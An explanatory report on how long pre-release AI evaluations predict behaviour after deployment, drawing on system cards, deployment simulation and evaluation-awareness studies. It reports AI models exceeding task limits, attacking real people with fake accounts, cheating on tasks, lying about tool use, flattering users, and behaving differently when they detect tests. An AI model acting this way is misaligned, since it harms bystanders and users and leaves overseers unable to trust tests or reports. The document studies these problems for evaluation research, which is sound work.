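# How long pre-deployment evaluations of AI models stay reliable after release

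## What an evaluation predicts, and what can change after release

In a pre-deployment evaluation, a company's staff and often some outside testers measure what an AI model can do and how it behaves before the company releases it. They test capability, such as whether the model can find security flaws in software, and conduct, such as whether it misleads users about its work. Developers publish much of this in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. The testers work for days or weeks on one version of the model, but other people rely on the results for much longer to predict what the model will do. A bank may use them to choose a supplier, and a regulator may consult them a year later.

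Suppose a developer states that a model gives disallowed advice in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses. A reader cannot tell which version the testers ran, whether it could search the web or open files, whether a filter stood between the model and the user, or whose requests the testers used. People trying to break the model's rules will produce a different rate from people asking about recipes and tax forms. The claim also lacks an end date, so a buyer who finds it next spring will assume it is still true.

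OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a real failure rate of this size. In one test, the model withstood 99.99% of attempts by a user to override its higher-ranking instructions, so it failed once in 10,000 attempts. An automated program wrote these attacks, so the figure doesn't measure how often the model would fail on customers' messages. Two other results in the card show how much the choice of attacks matters. Both concern indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. On OpenAI's own test, the model withstood 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attackers, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of fifteen attempts would succeed. If OpenAI's failure rate of 0.21% held for every attempt and the attempts were independent, that chance would be only about 3%. Harder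 attacks or a different set-up must account for the difference.

OpenAI says it tested the model on difficult user requests without the filters and other safeguards of the finished product, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also says that scores published at a model's launch describe the version tested at that time. Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI had corrected the model's published health scores because the test had been misconfigured.

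### Lead time

Weather forecasters attach a date to every prediction. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts the position of each storm's centre at intervals from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, its staff measure how far each forecast was from the storm's actual position. For the Atlantic in 2025, *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average error of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours, 53.4 at 48 hours and 162 at 120 hours. A single figure for the accuracy of hurricane forecasts would mean very little, because the error depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. Forecasters also describe progress by how far ahead they can predict. Google DeepMind's AI model made three-day forecasts as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*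 (2026), an AFP report.

For an AI model, lead time is the time from an evaluation until someone uses its result to make a prediction. If testers finish on 1 August, the company releases the model on 1 September and a customer relies on the result on 1 December, the lead time is four months, even though the model was released only three months earlier.

Hurricane forecasting is an imperfect comparison because forecasters get more feedback. They issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 and could check them within days, whereas an AI developer has a few major releases a year to learn from. A provider can also change its model during the period an evaluation is meant to cover, while the physics of a storm stays the same throughout a forecast.

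### Rates, abilities and "never"

An evaluation may support a prediction about how often a behaviour occurs, what a model can do, or what will never happen. The reliability of these predictions changes in different ways after release.

A misbehaviour rate, the share of responses that show some defined undesired behaviour, depends on both the model and the requests it receives. Suppose medical questions make up 1% of requests and lead to the behaviour once in 1,000 responses, while all other requests lead to it once in 100,000. The overall rate is about 2 in 100,000. If medical questions grow to 5% of requests, the rate triples to about 6 in 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed. The rate falls if their share shrinks, so a forecast may turn out too high or too low.

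Evidence that a model can do something remains reliable after release. If the model solved a hard programming task in August, the same weights (the numbers set by training) can solve it in December. Evidence that a model can't do something is much weaker, because the testers have shown only that it failed with their own prompts and tools. Alan Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 essay from the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of GPT-3. After its release, people discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and performance on numerous tasks rose unexpectedly. Predictions that a model can't do something therefore err mostly by underestimating it, because later users find abilities that the testers missed.

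A prediction that a model will never do something is the most fragile kind, because a single case refutes it. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, when stuck on very hard hacking problems, would attack a honeypot, a decoy service outside its assigned task. Astra never did, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack in 55.4% of cases at its highest effort setting. OpenAI warned that this result did not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. The same system card reports a counterexample, so a prediction that Astra would never act maliciously outside its task was already wrong at release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, placed Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. The model took malicious actions outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet,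 and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, and the institute does not yet know how far that influenced its behaviour.

### Five things that change

Between the test and the day someone relies on it, five things can change:

- The inputs change as users bring new questions, adapt to the model's answers and find uses that nobody intended, as *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds new tools, world events and seasonal shifts to the causes.
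- The served system changes when the provider alters anything that helps to produce the answer: the weights, the standing instructions known as the system prompt, the filters, tools and memory, or the software that runs it all. A release log may miss some of this. In a study of one company's deployed agent, *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) found that performance also changed outside the recorded releases.
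- The weights change when a customer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. The customer then has a model that the original testers never saw.
- People become more skilled at using the model. They share prompts, build software around it and learn to get past its refusals. Users jailbroke GPT-4, or got it to ignore its rules, shortly after its release, as Chan notes.
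- Exposure, the number of uses the model has had, grows every day. Model and users may both stay the same, yet a failure too rare for the testers to have seen gets another chance to occur with each use.

Repeating the original test will not catch all of this. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that a claim made at release can become out of date without the system ever failing a release-time test. For instance, an agent's memory may fill with outdated assumptions, or a tool may begin to return something different under the same name. A test that starts with an empty memory and a fixed copy of the tool would still give the same score as before. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes rechecking only the steps of the argument affected by a model update, a revised prompt or a new type of request, rather than discarding the whole evaluation at the first change.

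Grading can change too. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, shifts in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement until the analysis corrected for them. A change in score is evidence about the system only if the graders, human or automatic, applied the same standard both times.

### Days and uses

Two models released on the same day can differ greatly in exposure, the number of responses they have produced. At the earlier failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a service that produces a million responses a day will have about 100 failures a day, while a pilot project that produces 1,000 a day will have one every ten days on average. After a month, the service will have had a thousand times the exposure of the pilot.

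Depending on what an evaluation predicts, its reliability may decline with calendar time or with the amount of use. Provider updates, news events and the spread of new prompting tricks depend mostly on how much time has passed. A prediction that something will never happen is less likely to hold as use grows, so a month without failures in a small pilot is weak evidence that a large service will go even a day without one. The failure rate per response doesn't necessarily rise with use, but the number of people affected does.

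The unit of use also matters, because one request to an agent may set off hundreds of separate actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) observes that long-running models have more opportunities to take unwanted actions because they are persistent. During limited internal use of such a model, OpenAI saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. Counting only requests would have understated that model's exposure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about exposure and failures may be impossible to recover later, so operators also have to start counting early.

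### Calibration and baselines

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities or rates agree with what then happens. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain about 70% of the time. Calibration can depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. The hurricane forecasters estimate the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a storm, and they made 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the probabilities for the next 48 hours were generally well calibrated, but those for the next seven days were too low in the 10–30% range, where storms formed more often than forecast.

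A predicted misbehaviour rate is simpler to check. If a developer predicts 10 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate is 30 per 100,000, the prediction was too low by a factor of three.

Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. Someone who announces the long-run average every day may be perfectly calibrated and never help anybody decide whether to carry an umbrella. A small error is no proof of skill either, since the thing predicted may hardly have moved. Forecasters therefore compare their error with that of a simple baseline:

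skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The Hurricane Center's baseline for a storm's path is CLIPER5, a model that combines the typical behaviour of past storms with the current storm's motion and uses no information about the present state of the atmosphere. Official forecasts in 2025 had a skill of 52% at 12 hours and 72% at 48 hours. Together with the errors given earlier, these figures imply that the baseline missed by about 42 nautical miles at 12 hours and 190 at 48. The forecasters' error therefore grew with lead time, and so did their advantage over the baseline. A coastal town can use the error to decide how wide an area to prepare, while forecasters can use skill to judge whether their work adds anything.

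The simplest baseline for an AI system is persistence, the prediction that the next value will equal the last one observed. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) applies it to models' test scores. Suppose that misbehaviour ran at 12 cases per 100,000 responses in October and 13 in November. Persistence would be off by 1. A more elaborate method that predicted 15 would be off by 2, twice the baseline's error, which gives it a skill of −100%. The baseline can be hard to beat in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour at OpenAI and found no overall improvement on the preceding model's rates.

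A forecaster who relies on persistence assumes that what has not happened will not happen. For a very rare event, this forecaster is right every day until the event occurs, so a short record cannot distinguish them from one who understands the risk.

### Scoring the evaluators

Chan proposes scoring evaluators in the same way, using what he calls prediction evaluations. Evaluators run an initial set of tests on a model and then predict the results of further tests before anyone runs them. If they cannot predict those results, he argues, they probably cannot predict what the model will do in the real world.

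In his worked example, a regulator must approve certain high-risk models. The developer submits a model with its test results. The regulator builds new tests in the same category of task but with more varied inputs. It describes these tests in detail to the developer's staff, who stay in a monitored setting where they cannot try the tests on the model. The staff predict whether the model will succeed at each test, and someone then runs the tests. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the developer has little idea how its results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more evaluation, require closer monitoring or block the release until the predictions improve.

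The 50% mark is too lenient when most of the answers are the same. If a model passes 90% of the tests, a developer that always predicts a pass will score 90% without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a standard that avoids this problem, which is to compare the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A statistical method could also serve as the baseline. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted new models' benchmark scores from older models' scores and a few of the new model's own. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the median error was 12.0 points with one known score, 7.2 with five and 3.7 with ten. A developer that cannot predict capability test results more accurately than this has shown no special insight into its own model.

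Underestimating a dangerous ability may do more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator that punishes underestimates more heavily will encourage developers to exaggerate. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the prediction itself.

He raises two doubts about scoring developers on their predictions. A developer might gain as much confidence by running a wider range of tests, and nobody may predict such results well, which would make it pointless to score each developer separately. The first doubt is serious where extra tests take little time or money. But no set of tests covers everything users will do, and a record of past predictions gives a regulator some basis for trusting a developer's judgement about what the tests miss.

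As Chan describes it, the exercise measures how well evaluators use one set of tests to predict the results of another, and both sets may be run in the same week. To measure prediction over time, someone must commit to a forecast, wait until people have used the model, and then repeat the same measurement on what users received.

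## How well tests before release predicted the first weeks of use

OpenAI has come closest to doing this in public. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, Williams and colleagues predicted how often the model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then counted how often it did so in real conversations from 7 to 21 days after release. They also made the same kind of forecast retrospectively for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, whose results already existed.

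### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, assumes that next month's users will ask for roughly what last month's users asked for. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and delete whatever followed. The part they keep is called the prefix.
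2. They give each prefix to the new model, which writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The researchers write a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and freeze it. The share of replies that the grader flags becomes the forecast.
5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

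Every message has the same chance of selection, so each kind of request appears in the sample about as often as users make it, and the flagged share can serve directly as a predicted rate. OpenAI's older Challenging Prompts tests can't be used this way, because staff built them from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

The forecast, which the paper writes as r_c(X → Y), is the share of a new model X's replies that show a kind of misbehaviour c when X answers prefixes from an older model Y's conversations. It is meant to predict r_c(X), the share when X answers its own users. For GPT-5.4, the prefixes came from conversations with GPT-5.2.

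Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour concern content, such as harassment, extremism or help with violent crime. The other nine concern honesty and conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, and for the nine honesty and conduct kinds it could also read the model's written chain of thought.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from other companies' software. A business that builds its own product on GPT-5.4 therefore can't assume these rates apply to its customers.

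### Rises and falls

Nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour had both a simulation and a Challenging Prompts test. Over three changes of model, that gave each method 27 predictions of whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Simulation got 20 right and the Challenging Prompts got 16.

The gap was wider for large changes. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the Challenging Prompts in 7, which is about what chance would give. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no direction.

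The simulated and real rates moved in opposite directions only once, for sexual content in GPT-5.2. The simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 replies, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. Some predictions in the right direction understated the size of the change. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rate of hateful content rose from 14.3 to 25.1, while the real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0.

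### Predicted rates against a forecast of no change

Predicting the rate itself is harder. Across the three models, most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which treats a doubling from 2 to 4 the same as one from 200 to 400.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so reusing an earlier model's rates can also produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for persistence, which reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The median errors are also close, at factors of 1.47 and 1.53. The following table gives seven of the 20 results.

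| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's rate, used as the persistence forecast | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
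| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools, which persistence missed. For fabricated facts, persistence came close to the real rate, while simulation predicted less than half of it. Simulation's forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 that concern content.

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance how they would compare the methods. Suppose the forecast for some misbehaviour is p, and the graders flag K of N real replies. The score is

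−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. The formula penalises a forecast more heavily when it assigned a lower probability to the count that followed. A forecast of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty if even one case occurred, so the team converted each count of K cases in N replies into a rate of (K + ½)/(N + 1).

Simulation scored better than persistence, the forecast of no change, for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. To test the difference, the team assumed that each of the 20 results was equally likely to favour either method and calculated the average difference in score for every possible combination, about a million in all. About 66% of the combinations favoured simulation at least as much as the real result did (p = 0.66), so simulation did not beat persistence overall.

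A few common misbehaviours largely determine this average. Simulation's loss on fabricated facts roughly cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and its failure on calculator hacking was nearly as large as the remaining deficit.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better in the cases that mattered, where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It had a smaller error than persistence for 8 of these 11 kinds of misbehaviour, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The comparison favours simulation, though, because persistence forecasts no change and is bound to do badly on cases chosen because they changed. Before release, nobody can know which cases those will be.

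Before release, a developer can compare the simulated rate of each misbehaviour with the old rate. In the final GPT-5.4 figures, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight kinds of misbehaviour. The real rate then moved in the direction the simulation had predicted for five of them, and in the opposite direction for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking. A large predicted change is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak grounds for announcing that a problem has gone away.

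### Forecasts revised after release

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It later made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. But by the time they registered the new forecasts, the period they were predicting had been over for almost four weeks.

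After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes in the baselines. They had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates, and they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes made simulation look better by comparison. The table gives the p-value at each stage, and a small value is evidence that simulation was the better method.

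| Analysis | Against persistence | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April, before anyone saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final analysis, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final advantage over the Challenging Prompts has a p-value just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmation because they corrected the analysis after seeing the outcome. Only the forecasts of 6 March could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not beat either baseline by a statistically significant margin.

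### The test environment and the changed prompts

The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The behavior appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before that model's release. For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

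Two different things could have caused a miss like this. The simulated environment may not have matched the real one, or GPT-5.4's users may have written different prompts from GPT-5.2's. The team separated the two by adding another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own conversations:

- The gap between this new simulation and GPT-5.4's real rate comes from the environment, because the model and the prompts are the same in both.
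- The gap between the new simulation and the original forecast comes from the prompts, because the model and the environment are the same in both.

The two errors can partly cancel each other. The environment accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. If it had been perfectly faithful, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed this.

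Error from an unfaithful test environment is present on the day of release and doesn't grow with time. Error from changes in what people ask does grow, but it was still modest after one to three weeks. The team stopped measuring at 21 days, so its results don't cover how fast this error grows later. The team also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, and concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have made better prefixes than the long historical window it used.

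### Simulating an agent's tools

In a chat, the conversation so far contains almost everything the model needs. But an agent that writes software may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, databases or websites outside the conversation. It is often impossible to restore all of these to their earlier state. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems instead could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

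Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.5, which was then unreleased, to replay the last turn of each of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used GPT-5.4 for coding. Whenever GPT-5.5 called a tool, GPT-5.4 simulated the tool's response. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a searchable collection of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services.

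Another copy of GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated ending to each session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra material, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all of it, it did so 49.5% of the time, so it did no better than guessing.

A more capable judge might still tell the simulated sessions from the real ones, and convincing tool responses don't guarantee accurate rates of misbehavior. The team checked the rates by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and OpenAI reports that the simulated rates matched the real ones to roughly within the margin of error. The simulation also suggested that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Few outside testers could repeat this, because the team used only sessions for which it had the complete code. For ordinary chats, outsiders can replay public conversations instead, though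 the average error is larger (a factor of 2.44 against 1.75).

OpenAI still uses the method. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Another advantage of real conversations over invented ones is that they don't look like tests. If a model detects that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently as a result, the test will predict ordinary use poorly from the first day.

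Williams and colleagues showed finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the traditional tests as tests, compared with about 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py, often gave the tests away.

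The team also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for unprompted statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The model made such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from the alignment tests and in 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers found none in tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming problems, even though the other copy, when asked, had recognised nearly all of these as tests.

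Newer models think about testing much more than older ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

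These figures rely on models writing down what they are thinking, which is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. For instance, 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A model that can do this can also think about being tested without writing that down. Deployment simulation has the same weakness, because its graders need the chain of thought to detect some kinds of dishonesty.

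### Whether recognising a test changes conduct

Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya wrote in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that this awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. The best evidence comes from experiments that change what a model believes about its situation without changing the task.

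One such experiment gave Claude Fable 5.2, another of Anthropic's models, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the researcher added an opening line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes these results as very tentative, and they come from a single task. If they hold more widely, a developer that measured cheating only in clearly labelled tests could underestimate it in unlabelled work by a factor of about five.

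OpenAI researchers found an error in the opposite direction when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and false descriptions moved its results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly.

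The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour announced a test and also revealed that the test was about conduct. Both experiments are consistent with the idea that a model responds to what it infers the tester wants. If so, adding a fixed margin can't correct for evaluation awareness, because a model may look better or worse depending on what it infers the test is for.

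Researchers can also intervene inside the model. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*'s system card, Anthropic described suppressing internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, many of them linked to a situation seeming fake. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, suppressing the feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. This suggests that the model's awareness of being tested had improved its results, though suppressing a feature may also disrupt other processing in the model.

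For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge examine readings of the model's internal state during an automated audit of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the audit's results to predict behaviour in real use.

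In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. It used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better in similar situations, but they disagree on whether this is because training improved or because the models detect that they are being tested. An improvement from training should carry over to real use, but it may not if the models are only detecting the test.

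AISI's investigators then recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) concludes that testers should treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can do real harm.

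Good results warrant more caution, because the model may have noticed it was being tested. Replaying ordinary conversations largely avoids this problem for common misbehaviour. But some situations, such as an opportunity to attack a stranger's software, almost never arise in ordinary traffic, so testers still have to invent them and risk the model noticing.

### Early-warning tests for scheming

Some tests try to predict abilities that a model doesn't have yet. They look for components of a dangerous ability so that the developer can prepare before the whole ability appears. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checked whether a set of these tests had worked.

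Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, built the early-warning tests in May 2024. They covered two components of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers or users. The components were reasoning about itself and keeping track of what somebody else knows. In an example of the first, the model has to write an email containing a certain word, notice that a filter is blocking the word, and remove it from the filter's list. In an example of the second, it has to use a doctor's email to order party supplies without letting the parent discover the baby's sex. Apollo published tests of scheming itself in December 2024, and later ran both sets on 22 models, 100 times per test.

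Apollo wanted to find a reliable rule for ruling out scheming, for example that no model scoring below 0.3 on the early tests would score above 0.1 on scheming. It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each of three levels of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. At many of the useful settings, models that scored below the early-test threshold went on to show scheming.

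The easy versions of the early tests had some predictive value, but the hard versions had none or were misleading. Apollo says this is because passing each hard version required one unexpected insight. Without a hint, even very capable models didn't think to check whether a filter was changing their words, so they scored zero, which was weak evidence of whether they could scheme.

Even this result overstates how well the early tests predicted later scores, because Apollo knew both sets of scores when it looked for a relationship between them. A forecaster in May 2024 would have had to choose the thresholds without knowing the later scores. On the other hand, the analysis was quick and covered a small set of tests, and the scheming tests measured a mixture of what models could do and what they were inclined to do. Apollo judged the predictive power clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions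 and recommends testing for the dangerous ability itself wherever possible.

All 22 models took both sets of tests, so changes in users or software after release can't explain why the early tests predicted poorly. The early tests were too weakly related to the ability they were supposed to predict, so running them again closer to a release would not have helped.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

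OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published an explanation the following week in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update had done well in the tests before release. OpenAI had also tried it on a small share of real users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-deployment test for sycophancy that might have confirmed their impression. The company relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

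OpenAI believes several changes together caused the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so this signal probably encouraged flattery. The trial with real users had a similar bias because it recorded whether people liked the model.

Neither source of error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts can explain the failure, because that trial used real, recent requests and the actual product. Nobody had predicted a rate of sycophancy. Deployment simulation might have caught the sycophancy in its audit for new kinds of misbehaviour, if the auditor counted flattery as a fault. It would have been less likely to reveal harm that builds up over weeks of conversation, because the model writes only one new reply to each prefix.

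After OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model in 2026, it built adversarial tests from the incidents it had seen. OpenAI reports that the model behaved more safely in real use as it improved on these tests. This is encouraging evidence that such tests predict behavior, although they cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI was tracking two problems similar to the one it had missed in GPT-4o: reinforcing users' delusions and encouraging them to depend emotionally on the model. Simulation predicted 10.6 cases of encouraged dependence per 100,000 replies, slightly fewer than for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 32.1.

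## When users and their requests change

Changes in what people asked caused only modest errors in OpenAI's forecasts for the first weeks of use. Over longer periods, new users arrive and events give people new things to ask about. Researchers call this kind of change in a model's inputs "distribution shift."

### How a new mix of requests changes the overall rate

In the earlier example, a larger share of medical questions tripled a model's overall failure rate. In general, that rate is the average of the rates for each kind of request, with each one weighted by its share of the traffic:

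overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

The table applies this formula to real shares and invented failure rates. The shares come from *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), which used a language model to classify conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. A lookup is a simple factual query, and research means gathering information on a more complex question.

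| Kind of request | Failures per 100,000 requests of this kind (invented) | Share in the first ten days | Share in the last ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 5 | 62.4% | 49.2% |
| Research | 20 | 12.7% | 19.2% |
| Writing text | 100 | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Everything else | 20 | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| Overall failures per 100,000 | | 15.5 | 21.9 |

The overall rate rises by 41% in six months, and writing tasks account for most of the increase. A test based on April's requests would have given a rate that was accurate in April but almost 30% too low by the end of September.

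As long as the failure rate for each kind of request stays constant, the overall rate stays between the lowest and highest of those rates, here 5 and 100 failures per 100,000 requests. Separate published rates therefore stay useful for longer than an average, because customers can weight them by their own mix of requests. A firm that uses this model only to draft documents should expect about 100 failures per 100,000 requests from the first day.

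In practice, the rate for each category also changes. People may ask harder questions about the same subject, and a broad category such as "writing text" covers both birthday messages and legal threats. Finer categories would reduce this problem, but each would contain fewer test cases, so its rate would be less certain.

### New users and old habits

The mix of requests to Copilot changed mainly because the mix of users changed, and people who joined later behaved differently from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson also followed 11,905 people from what was probably their first conversation, and found that individuals largely kept to their habits. The length of a person's sentences, which the researchers used as a measure of complexity, grew only 6–10% over their time with the service. The changes across all users were about three times as large, and the differences between occasional and frequent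 users were about ten times as large.

On this evidence, a forecast should stay accurate longer for a tool used by one firm's accountants than for a consumer service that is growing quickly. The number of new users since the test may be a better measure of how outdated the forecast is than the number of days. But six months of data from one product in 2024 can't show how people adapt over several years.

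*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that the range of topics ChatGPT users brought to the service widened steadily, with a marked rise after the release of GPT-4o, and that they asked more questions about health and mental health. Among Copilot users, by contrast, the number of different tasks and subjects fell by 10–30%. New models may explain part of the difference, since ChatGPT users received several during the study and people may try new things with a better model.

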